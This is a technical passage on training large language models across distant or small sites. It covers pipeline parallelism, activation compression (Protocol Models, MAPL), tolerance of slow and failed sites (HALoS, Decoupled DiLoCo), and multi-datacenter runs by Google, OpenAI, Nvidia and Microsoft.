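If the gap is more than about sevenfold, no amount of data is enough. Data may run out at a much smaller gap, since 33 trillion tokens is more than twice what DeepSeek-V3 used. The larger factors are also uncertain. With exponents of 0.37, the last factor would be 19 instead of 11.

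Developers often overtrain because a smaller model takes less computation to run. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on over 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla ratio. Generating one token takes 2 operations per weight, so the 90-billion-parameter model uses 3.6 × 10¹¹ fewer operations per token than the 270-billion-parameter one. After about 25 trillion tokens of use, these savings equal the extra computation spent on training. If the developer would have chosen the smaller model at a single site anyway, the extra computation is not a penalty of splitting.

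### Dividing the layers among sites

For a larger model, the developer can use pipeline parallelism between sites. Suppose four sites share the 270-billion-parameter model, which has 84 layers. Each site then holds 21 layers, or 67.5 billion parameters, which take 945 GB at 14 bytes each.

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. The vector's length, 16,384 in the example, is the model's width. In the forward pass, each site sends these vectors, called activations, to the next site, which returns a gradient of the same size in the backward pass.

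With 16-bit numbers and one million tokens per step, each of these transfers is 262 gigabits. A site in the middle of the pipeline uploads two of them, activations to the next site and gradients to the previous one. At 100 Mbps this takes 87 minutes, while the calculations take 64 seconds. Even if the uploads and calculations fully overlapped, the chips would work 1.2% of the time. Compressing the transfers 100-fold would cut the upload to 52 seconds, short enough to finish during the calculations.

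Local steps and larger batches do not help with this traffic, because every token has to cross every boundary. Replicas also have to synchronize, but each site exchanges only its own part of the model. With H = 50 and 150-fold compression, that adds 72 seconds of uploading to each 53-minute round, which fits in the link's remaining time.

### Pipeline bubbles

Engineers call the time that sites in a pipeline spend waiting for each other the bubble. With P sites and a batch cut into M pieces, its share of the whole step is:

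(P − 1) ÷ (M + P − 1)

With four sites and four pieces, the sites are idle 43% of the time. One million tokens make 488 texts of 2,048 tokens, and if each text is a separate piece, the idle share falls to 0.6%. Slow links add idle time, because later sites must also wait for the first piece to cross them. If a transfer takes as long as a calculation, each link counts as another site in the formula, and the idle share doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%.

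The bubble is therefore minor with a few sites and many pieces. It grows with the number of sites, reaching 49% with 32 sites and 32 pieces. Memory can limit the number of pieces, since a site has to keep the intermediate results for each piece until that piece's gradient comes back, or recompute them.

In an asynchronous pipeline, sites avoid the bubble by starting on new data before finishing the previous update. The weights may then change between the forward and backward passes on a piece of data, which makes its gradient less accurate. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) warns that this can make training unstable but points to PipeMare, an asynchronous method that still converged.

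### Why wide layers need less bandwidth

Doubling a model's width doubles the data sent across each boundary but quadruples the weights in each layer, and therefore the computation per token. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. In their simplified version, multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, but the result to be sent contains only n² numbers.

They tested it with 12 servers, each holding one layer on a single V100, a chip two generations older than the H100. At 500 Mbps, the chips worked for the following share of the time:

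| Model | Width | No added latency | 100 ms latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 768 | 18% | 3% |
| "xxlarge" | 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-3 size | 12,288 | 82% | 60% |

Placing more layers at each site also helps, because it increases the computation at each site without increasing the traffic between sites. With three layers per server and 8-bit activations, chips running a model of width 4,096 were busy 90% of the time when no latency was added. An H100 computes faster than a V100, so it would need a faster link to stay equally busy.

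Tensor parallelism, which exchanges data within every layer, benefits much less from a wider model. If the four sites in the example divided every layer among themselves, each would upload about 250 times as much as in the pipeline, and a single step would take 15 days at 100 Mbps. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that splitting layers over 500 Mbps links becomes practical only above a width of 65,536, four times the width in the example.

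### SWARM

A fixed pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest member and stops if one drops out. In SWARM, several machines hold each stage of the model, and every piece of data takes its own route:

1. A program called a trainer checks a shared directory for the machines that currently serve the first stage.
2. It sends the piece to the machine with the least accumulated processing time, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as many pieces.
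3. It chooses a machine in each later stage the same way. If one fails to respond, the trainer picks another.
4. Once a stage has processed enough data, its machines average their gradients and update their weights.

Machines can also move from the least busy stage to the busiest, by default every five minutes.

Queues at each machine keep the chips supplied with work despite latency. With layers of width 4,096, adding about 100 milliseconds of latency raised the time per batch from 44 to 48 minutes with SWARM and from 40 to 109 minutes with GPipe, a conventional fixed pipeline.

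Ryabinin and colleagues then trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 low-power T4 chips, in cloud servers that the provider could reclaim at any time. The loss curve was similar to that of a conventional run on 128 A100s. But the model was unusual because all the layers within each stage shared one set of weights, so it had only 1 billion parameters while needing as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model.

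In separate speed tests, this model reached 92% of its ideal throughput (its speed with a perfect network) on the T4s and 66% on 56 A100s. With ordinary layers, the figures were 46% and 32%. The 46% fits Long's description of such training as about twice as slow over 200 Mbps links.

### Why errors in activations build up

Sites cannot compress activations as freely as weight updates. Error feedback can correct a compressed update later, and errors from different replicas partly cancel when the updates are averaged. But the next pipeline stage must use the activations immediately, so an error at one boundary passes through every later layer and returns to earlier layers through the gradients.

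If compression adds an error of 1% at every boundary and the layers at each site enlarge existing errors by 20%, the error is 3.6% after three boundaries and 14 times as large as the signal after 31. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with depth in this way if the weights and activations are large enough. In the paper's tests with an 8-layer model, training failed to converge when the target was 100-fold compression, whether by keeping only the largest entries, by low-rank approximation or by quantization.

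### Protocol Models

Ramasinghe and colleagues work at Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet. Their solution restricts the model so that the compressed activations contain everything the next site needs. Pluralis also calls this solution Protocol Models.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to the token's vector. If layers could add only multiples of (1, 2, 3), the total they add would also be a multiple of (1, 2, 3), and a site could send one number instead of three. Ramasinghe and colleagues use vectors of 4,096 entries and let the layers add only combinations of 40 patterns, which form a subspace. A site then needs to send only 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096, about 100 times fewer.

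The vector also contains a starting value that depends on the token and does not fit these patterns. The sender subtracts the part that does not fit, and the receiver looks it up in its own table and adds it back. The gradients sent back use the same 40 patterns. AdamW would push the weights out of the subspace, so Ramasinghe and colleagues modified the optimizer. They also let the subspace shift slightly every 500 steps. The restriction adds about 1% to the calculation time.

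Their tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, at one layer per chip, show the gain in speed:

| Links | Compression | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Mbps | None | 36 |
| 80 Mbps | 100-fold | 592 |
| 100 Gbps | None | 603 |

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 32 stages on 64 chips in North America, Europe and Asia, over links of 60 to 350 Mbps. With compression, training ran as fast as in a single cloud region, while the uncompressed version ran 13 times slower.

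Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless because the receiving site recovers the exact vector. The restriction on the layers could still make the model learn less, but it did not in their own test, where a 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.53 with the restriction and 12.61 without it.

### A test by other researchers

Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, found a large loss of quality from the same method. They compared it with their own method, MAPL, in which each boundary learns its own patterns during training. All models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the table gives their losses with four stages:

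| Parameters | Compression | No compression | Subspace Networks | MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 4-fold | 3.13 | 3.39 | 3.16 |
| 500 million | 6-fold | 2.84 | 3.09 | 2.79 |
| 1 billion | 8-fold | 2.68 | 3.05 | 2.72 |

At 1 billion parameters, the loss with Subspace Networks falls between those of the uncompressed models with 150 million and 500 million parameters. Interpolating between them gives a roughly 20-fold computation penalty, at a far lower compression ratio than Pluralis uses. Janson and colleagues did not tune the shared settings separately for each method, which may have put Subspace Networks at a disadvantage.

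MAPL's gap of 0.04 at 1 billion parameters corresponds to about 40% more computation. But at 500 million parameters, MAPL did better than no compression, so differences this small may be due to chance.

Errors built up slowly in these tests. Going from four stages to eight raised the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model by 0.03 with Subspace Networks and 0.01 with MAPL.

Stronger compression barely raised the loss but sharply lowered test scores. Janson and colleagues doubled MAPL's compression ratio to 16-fold by replacing groups of numbers with codes from a shared list. The loss rose to 2.76, and the average score on four tests of everyday reasoning and school science fell from 43.3% to 32.4%, close to the 31% expected from guessing.

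### Pluralis's public runs

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public runs. The first, in September 2025, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36.6 billion tokens, using more than 1,700 consumer chips by Pluralis' count. That was about 5 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the Chinchilla ratio.

The second run, Pluralis-8B, finished in 2026 and was much longer. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes 40 days of training on 500 billion tokens, using machines from 330 contributors. The model had 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages, and the sites compressed its activations about 100-fold. Machines serving the same stage averaged 5% of their weights in the background every 20 steps instead of exchanging gradients, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

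The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Its throughput per unit of peak chip speed was 63% of what a conventional program achieves on H100s in one place, so it needed about 1.6 times as much chip capacity for the same speed. Once machines met the minimum bandwidth for joining, latency and chip type limited their speed more than bandwidth did.

Avraham and colleagues describe the difference between their final loss and that of a centralized run as small. This is hard to reconcile with the 14% gap that Janson and colleagues measured at 1 billion parameters, unless the centralized model in Avraham and colleagues' comparison had the same restriction on its layers.

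The run is weaker evidence about ordinary internet connections than one might expect from the number of contributors. In a snapshot of the run's dashboard, Pluralis supplied 92% of the computing power. Contributors could run only the middle stages, while the first and last ran on cloud machines with fast links. Pluralis's machines also did all the averaging.

Avraham and colleagues expect the square-cube law to make larger models easier to train this way. More stages would offset part of the gain, because each piece returned to its trainer between stages. In September 2026, Pluralis tested direct transfers between machines by training a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens.

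Other companies claim much larger pipelines. 0G Labs (2026) says that its 107-billion-parameter DiLoCoX run used "ordinary 1 Gbps internet connections", though Import AI described the links as simulated. In *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos announces pretraining at the 100-billion-parameter scale and says its system supports many stages with little loss of throughput. Both companies are promoting their own systems.

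### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their many sub-networks (experts) for each token. They need much more memory for the same amount of calculation than models that use all their parameters, because memory depends on the total number of parameters and calculation depends on the active ones. According to MLCommons (2026), an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, all major new generative models of the past two years use only part of their parameters at a time, often through this design.

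The table shows how many 16-H100 sites it would take to hold each of four such models at 14 bytes per parameter, not counting intermediate results. Two of the models are from Marin, an open project. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes the project's current run.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 0.3 TB | 1 |
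| Marin MoE V1 | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1.8 TB | 2 |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 7.5 TB | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 9.4 TB | 8 |

Avoiding mixture-of-experts models would make training much slower. Hall reports that the 129-billion-parameter model trained 3.6 times as fast as Marin's best recipe for conventional models, and in theory could have trained 6.7 times as fast. A small site can still train a mixture-of-experts model with up to about 90 billion total parameters.

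The design also makes slow links a bigger problem. With data parallelism, an update for DeepSeek-V3 is 18 times as large as for a conventional model with the same calculation per token. With pipeline parallelism across eight sites, each site would hold about 4.6 billion active parameters and take 4.4 seconds to process a million tokens. Because DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168, a site in the middle of the pipeline would need 23 seconds to upload the activations and gradients for those tokens at 100 Mbps, even with 100-fold compression. Its chips would therefore work at most 19% of the time.

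Developers can also place different experts at different sites. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) proposed this for volunteers' home computers, and Epoch AI mentions a 2025 method, SPES, that also spreads experts across machines. Each site then needs memory only for its own experts, but a token may have to travel to another site and back at every layer that contains experts. In a model with 60 such layers, using one remote expert per layer would require 240 transfers per token over the forward and backward passes, compared with two at each pipeline boundary. Even inside a data center, DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could be sent to. Ryabinin and colleagues say the 2020 method needs links of at least 1 Gbps.

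## Slow sites, failures and mixed hardware

The examples so far have identical sites that never fail. In practice, some sites have slower chips or connections than others, and any site can lose power, hardware or its internet link. In ordinary data parallelism and the original DiLoCo, an exchange cannot finish until every site has contributed, so each round takes as long as the slowest site.

### One slow site among ten

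In the 90-billion-parameter example with ten sites, H = 50 and 150-fold compression, each round consists of 71 minutes of training and 3.2 minutes of transfer. If the chips at one site run at half speed, that site trains for 142 minutes, and the other nine sit idle for about half of every round. The developer could leave the slow site out, or give it 25 steps per round so that it finishes with the others.

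| Treatment of the slow site | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| The others wait for it | 363 days |
| The developer leaves it out | 206 days |
| It takes half as many steps per round | 195 days |
| (Ten sites at full speed) | 186 days |

Waiting for the slow site is much worse than training without it. But the table measures only time, and mixing updates from different numbers of steps can change how much the model learns.

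A slow connection does less harm than slow chips if the sites compress their updates. With 150-fold compression, an exchange would take about ten minutes over T-Mobile's fixed wireless service and one minute over AT&T Fiber. Both are short compared with 71 minutes of training.

### How often at least one site is down

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware problems. That is one failure per 2,112 chip-days, or one every 5.8 years for a single chip. At this rate, a site with 16 chips would fail once every 132 days, and a network of 1,000 such sites would have a failure about every three hours.

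If each site is down for a share p of the time, and sites fail independently, the chance that at least one of N sites is down at a given moment is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A site that fails every 132 days and takes a day to repair is down 0.75% of the time. The table also shows the effect of one-hour repairs and of sites that keep working but finish late in 1% of rounds.

| Sites | At least one down, one-hour repairs | At least one down, one-day repairs | At least one late |
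|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 53% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2,880 | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Meta's chips were in a professionally run data center. Small sites without staff or backup power would probably fail more often.

If repairs took a day, a network of 1,000 sites that needed every site for each exchange would therefore hardly ever run. But on average only 7.5 sites would be down at once, so a network that could continue without them would lose 0.75% of its computation.

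### Stale updates

An update from a late site is stale, meaning that the site calculated it from weights that other sites have since changed. Suppose the loss is lowest when a certain weight equals 1, and the weight's shared value is 0. Two sites start from 0, and each moves its own copy to 1. If they average their changes, the shared value becomes 1. If a server instead applies each change in full as it arrives, the first moves the value to 1 and the second moves it to 2, which is as far from the best value as 0 was.

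Momentum makes this worse because the outer update keeps repeating part of the first movement before the second arrives. In *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024) identify the combination of momentum and stale updates as a key difficulty. In asynchronous local SGD, each site updates the shared weights as soon as it finishes its local steps. The researchers found that a simple version needed more updates than synchronized training to reach the same result, although it updated the weights more often.

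One remedy delays the momentum part of the outer update and gives slower sites fewer local steps. With models of up to 150 million parameters, this matched the perplexity of synchronized local SGD after the same number of updates, and took much less time. Synchronized local SGD also uses local steps, so this remedy doesn't recover any quality lost by using them.

Discarding stale updates can help or harm training, depending on the method. *HeLoCo* (June 2026) tested this with text in several languages. It reports that with more than three stale workers and a staleness of at least six, discarding their updates lowered the loss for the HeLoCo method and a related one called MLA. Discarding them raised the loss for an asynchronous version of Nesterov momentum, so even very old updates were still useful to that method.

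Slow sites can also skew what the model learns. If each site keeps a fixed part of the data, the data at slow sites has less influence because those sites contribute less often. In the HeLoCo experiments, differences in speed had a much smaller effect on the losses for individual languages when data was assigned to workers flexibly instead.

### HALoS

*HALoS* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a middle layer to asynchronous training. Workers send their updates to a local server in their region. The local server accumulates these and sends only the combined update to a global server over the slower links between regions. It then merges the latest global model into its own. No worker or server has to wait for the others.

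In the best cases Kim and colleagues tested, HALoS converged 7.5 times faster than DiLoCo and 2.1 times faster than asynchronous local SGD. HALoS depends on links being faster within a region than between regions. A group of data centers in one area can provide that, but small sites with ordinary internet connections have equally slow links to nearby and distant sites.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

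Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes most of the waiting but tries to keep updates from becoming very stale. It divides the chips into learners, each with its own replica and its own data. A central program called the synchronizer keeps the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. As *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes, the model has 24 fragments, and the system exchanges one of them at every step:

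1. Each learner trains without pausing and reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received the fragment.
2. The synchronizer waits for a quorum, the minimum number of learners that must report. One learner was enough in most of the tests.
3. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for other learners. This extra wait is the grace window.
4. It collects the fragment from every learner that has reported and combines their changes.
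5. It applies an outer update with Nesterov momentum and sends out the new fragment. Each learner overwrites its own copy when the fragment arrives.

An exchange can take up to two training steps without delaying any learner. The spare time is therefore:

2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

If each step takes 5 seconds, a quorum forms after 1 second and synchronization takes 4 seconds, the spare time is 5 seconds. The grace window uses only part of that time, which leaves a safety margin.

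When the synchronizer combines the changes, it gives each learner a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose a fast learner has taken 24 steps of one million tokens each, and a slow one has taken 12 such steps. The fast learner gets twice the weight of the slow one. A third learner that took 24 steps of half a million tokens each has processed as much data as the slow learner but gets half the slow learner's weight, because it spread the data over more steps with noisier gradients.

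An ordinary average of the learners' changes gets smaller as more learners report, and the number that report can vary from one exchange to the next. The changes point in nearly unrelated directions, so they partly cancel, and the average of 16 equally large changes is only about a quarter as large as each one. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averages the directions and the sizes separately and multiplies the results, except in the table that turns tokens into vectors. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, this raised the average score on seven vision tests from 28.2 to 33.6. With eight learners, the gain was smaller, from 34.2 to 37.6.

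### How a learner recovers

After a short stall, a learner resumes from its slightly old weights and receives the new fragments in the normal cycle. After a longer failure, it needs a fresh copy of the model and of AdamW's running averages, which it gets from another learner:

1. It connects to the synchronizer and waits for the next fragment, which has a time stamp.
2. It asks a healthy learner for a copy. That learner sends one once it has received the fragment with the same time stamp.
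3. While the copy is in transit, the recovering learner stores all new fragments, then applies them and starts training.

The other learners keep training during a recovery. The system limits each recovery to 24 steps, the time it takes to exchange every fragment once, so that the copy is never older than the rest of the system can tolerate.

The same procedure lets a developer add learners for part of a run. In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model was trained with four permanent learners and up to 12 temporary ones. With the same total computation, the extra learners cut the training time by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary data parallelism. The loss was 0.23% higher than without the extra learners.

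### Useful work under simulated failures

To test the design at a larger scale than it could run, Google simulated failures in systems of up to 2.4 million chips. Each simulated chip failed once a year on average, 5.8 times as often as the Llama 3.1 figures imply. With 1.2 million chips, that means a failure every 26 seconds. The table shows goodput, the share of the available chip time that went into useful training steps:

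| Setup | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all chips required | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Ordinary training, can continue with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

A failure interrupts only one learner, so it wastes less compute when learners are smaller. As a rule of thumb, a system with eight learners has the same goodput as a single learner with an eighth of the chips.

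Accounts of this result use different baselines. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares 88% with 27%, the figure for ordinary training that stops whenever a chip fails. The technical paper mainly compares it with 58%, the figure for ordinary training that can drop the failed chips and continue. The second baseline is fairer because Google already has systems that can do this.

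The benefit would also be smaller at the scale small sites might attempt. A network of 2,880 sites would have 46,080 chips. At the Llama 3.1 failure rate, the whole network would have failures about as often as 8,000 of the simulated chips, and even the smallest system in the table has far more chips than that. If recovery took tens of seconds, as in the simulation, even ordinary training would lose little time. Small sites need a method that continues through failures mainly because their repairs could take hours or days.

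### Mixed chips and the price of not waiting

The Decoupled DiLoCo team also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's TPU chips. Four learners used v5p chips and four used v6e chips, according to the paper's table and the announcement, although the paper's text says v5e. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10% of variation in speed. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven vision tests:

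| Rule for each exchange | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed when one has reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed when one has reported, after a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the synchronizer usually collected the fragment from only one learner at a time. The chips were always busy, but the model was clearly worse. A short wait let the synchronizer collect from enough other learners to restore the scores without leaving any chips idle.

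This is the clearest measurement of the penalty for not waiting for slower learners, but it covers only modest differences in speed. A grace window of at most one training step can include a learner that is 18% slower, but would often miss one that takes three times as long.

### Model quality against ordinary training

Google compared eight learners with ordinary training at three model sizes, without simulated failures:

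| Parameters | Tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled | Vision, ordinary | Vision, Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores support the team's conclusion that Decoupled DiLoCo matches ordinary training at every size, but its vision scores are lower in all three rows. In a longer run, which trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the two methods scored nearly the same, with 69.8 against 70.1 on text and 58.8 against 58.7 on vision.

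Simulated failures made little difference to that model's scores. With failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, it averaged 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters also stayed within a point of ordinary training on both averages, with and without failures.

After further training, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower than the ordinarily trained model on one test and higher on another. Without failures, the 5-billion-parameter version scored 18.6 against 21.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 35.4 against 23.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Differences this large and inconsistent suggest that single test scores are too noisy to reveal or rule out a compute penalty of a few percent.

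### The 12-billion-parameter run

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Douillard puts the bandwidth between the regions at 2 to 5 Gbps and says the system was "more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization methods".

The technical paper reports that Decoupled DiLoCo ran at about the same speed in four regions as with all eight learners in one place. Ordinary data parallelism over the same regions and links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, so the speedup is relative to that method, not to training in one data center. The team call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because they used only the minimum bandwidth available, and a developer planning a large run would reserve more.

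Distance added almost no time because each exchange fitted within a single training step, so the chips did not have to wait. The comparison covers speed but not the quality of the finished model.

By its own account, Core Automation, an AI company, trained a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 32 billion parameters at two sites about 9,000 miles apart, using different chips at each site and a 25 Gbps link between them. The numbers are plausible for a method with local steps, because a 16-bit update for the whole model would take about 20 seconds to send and a signal would need at least 72 milliseconds to travel between the sites. Over a 100 Mbps link, the same update would take 85 minutes.

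### From a few large learners to thousands of small ones

Core Automation's run had two sites, and Google's tests had at most 16 learners. The links in Google's 12-billion-parameter run carried 20 to 50 times as much data as the 100 Mbps connections in Rahman's model of small sites. These results are good evidence about joining a few data centers, but several parts of the method become harder with many small sites.

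In a 2-billion-parameter model trained without failures, going from eight learners to 16 lowered the vision score from 37.6 to 33.6 but left the text score almost unchanged, at 54.5 instead of 54.4. The Decoupled DiLoCo team expect the difference to shrink with larger models and more training data. They did not test hundreds of learners, where splitting the batch would lower quality in addition to any harm from stale updates.

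Small sites would also need stronger compression than Google used. Sending updates in 4 bits per number raised the loss by 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo works with 2-bit values and error feedback, in which each site stores the changes that compression leaves out and adds them to later updates. Combining error feedback with a quorum raises a problem, because a site that misses several exchanges would return with many old changes in its store.

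Recovery is the hardest part to transfer. In the 90-billion-parameter example, the weights and AdamW's running averages take up 900 GB, and a returning site would need 20 hours to download them at 100 Mbps. The other sites would complete about 16 rounds in that time, but Google's system allows a recovery to last at most one round. Downloading only the 16-bit weights would still take four hours, or more than three rounds, and the site supplying them would have less bandwidth for its own updates.

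## Frontier training across a few large data centers

Large AI companies avoid most of these difficulties by joining a few very large data centers with fiber reserved for training traffic. The sites can then synchronize after every step without reducing model quality, so the only remaining drawbacks are the time spent waiting and the expense of the network. Google and OpenAI have trained major models on several clusters at once, and Nvidia has measured the loss of speed between two distant sites. Microsoft and Google have also announced much larger networks, but the announcements do not show how efficiently a training run can use them.

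### Google's Gemini models

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several data centers. *Gemini*, the company's paper on the models, describes how Google grouped TPUv4 chips into "superpods" of 4,096, divided the model among the chips inside each superpod, and used data parallelism between superpods. Google's network was fast enough for the superpods to synchronize at every step. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run covered "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but Google does not disclose how many.

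The Gemini Team reports a goodput, or share of time spent on useful training steps, of 97% for its largest training job, up from 85%. It attributes the improvement to faster recovery from failures, because it restored the model from a working copy in memory instead of from storage. A run over several sites can therefore lose little time to failures. Goodput does not measure how much distance slows training, because it counts all the time spent on useful steps, even if a slow link makes each step longer.

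Google trained Gemini 2.5 in a similar way, on several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips in multiple data centers. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. After each one, the system paused for tens of seconds and then continued without the failed chips at about 97% of full speed. Waiting for replacements would have taken ten minutes or more.

The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and Google attributes the rest to failures. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats, so roughly 89% of the time went into new steps (0.934 × 0.955). There is no single-site run for comparison, and any delay within a step would count as computing time.

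The data centers may also have been close together. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require 2 to 20 pods and 20 to 200 MW. It suspects that the pods were in two to four neighboring buildings, possibly all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio.

### OpenAI's GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) mentions only that the company trained the model on Microsoft Azure supercomputers. In a company video, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that OpenAI "had to go to multicluster training" because no single cluster had enough computing capacity. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, includes a transcript of Tootoonchian's remarks.

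One campus can hold several clusters, so the run may not have covered a long distance. *Multicluster training*, another page on the site, quotes a paper on power use that it attributes to OpenAI. The paper describes training jobs that occupy "multiple datacenters in the same grid", but a power grid can cover many states. Kryś and colleagues also count GPT-4.5 among the models trained in more than one data center.

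### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

Nvidia compared training at two sites with training at one, a comparison missing from these accounts. It first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in a Chicago data center. It then trained the model on the same number of chips, split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away.

| | One site | Two sites |
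|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Round-trip latency between sites | none | 21 milliseconds |
| Share of peak chip speed used for training | 51% | 49% |
| Speed relative to one site | 100% | over 96% |

The split therefore made training about 4% slower. Nvidia's chip counts are inconsistent, since it also gives the total as 375 servers with eight chips each, or 3,000 in all. The test had only two sites and far fewer chips than a frontier run, and Nvidia was promoting its own training software. But the test held the model and the number of chips constant, so it measures the effect of distance much more directly than the Gemini figures do.

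A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of fiber and back. The measured latency was twice that, probably because the fiber route was longer than the direct distance and the network equipment added delays.

### Synchronizing within sites, then between them

Nvidia kept the long-distance traffic low by synchronizing in three stages. Suppose two sites have four chips each, every chip has a full copy of the model, and the gradient has eight entries:

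1. The chips at each site add up their gradients and divide the result among themselves, so each chip holds the site's total for two entries.
2. Each chip exchanges its two totals with the matching chip at the other site, and both add them up.
3. The chips at each site share their results until every chip has all eight entries.

Only the middle stage uses the long-distance link, which carries eight numbers in each direction. If every chip sent its own gradient to the other site, the link would carry 32. The saving grows with the number of copies of the model at each site.

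Nvidia's software also sends the data in small pieces while the chips are calculating. Each site keeps a complete set of the optimizer's running averages, which takes more memory than splitting one set across the sites but avoids extra long-distance traffic. Tensor parallelism is used only within each site.

Nvidia does not give the bandwidth between Chicago and Ashburn, but a rough calculation gives the bandwidth such a run would need. If the chips were H100s and each batch had 10 million tokens, a step at one site would take about 13 seconds. At each step, each site would have to send 340 billion 16-bit numbers, or 5.4 terabits, to the other. The link would need at least about 0.4 Tbps if the transfer overlapped fully with the computation. If the chips waited for the whole transfer, the link would need about 10 Tbps to keep the delay to 4% of the step. The latency of 21 milliseconds is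 less than 0.2% of the step.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has built a network for longer distances and many more chips. Its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network, which it calls the AI WAN (wide-area network). The network uses both new cables and older ones that Microsoft already owned.

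Connections are slower between racks than within them, and slower still between sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes racks of 72 chips that exchange data at 1.8 TB per second, or 14,400 Gbps. Between racks at the same site, each chip has 800 Gbps. *Multicluster training* quotes Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, as saying in 2025 that the AI WAN supports up to 400 Tbps. If 200,000 chips shared that capacity, each would have 2 Gbps, so it helps to combine the gradients within each site before sending them to other sites.

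Neighboring Fairwater sites have faster connections. Guthrie said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a one-petabit network would link two of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the same podcast that a single training job could combine these sites with the ones in Wisconsin.

In these statements, Microsoft describes what it designed the network to do, but does not name a model trained across Wisconsin and Atlanta or report a measured efficiency. Microsoft lists OpenAI among the network's intended users.

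Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, said that developers would need to train across several regions but that nobody had "really run into that problem yet". Microsoft supplied the computers for GPT-4.5, so his remark suggests that the clusters OpenAI used for it were in one region. But he may only have meant that no earlier run had needed so many chips.

### New networks for distant sites

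Google announced a comparable system, the Virgo network, in 2026. Google Cloud says Virgo can connect 134,000 TPU chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites. Within one data center, it carries up to 47 petabits per second. Google claims "near-linear scaling" for up to a million chips, which would mean that doubling the number of chips nearly doubles training speed. This too is an announced capability, not a measurement from a named training run. Google is also developing Decoupled DiLoCo, which needs much less bandwidth. Douillard says that keeping ever more chips in close synchronization is becoming a significant logistical challenge.

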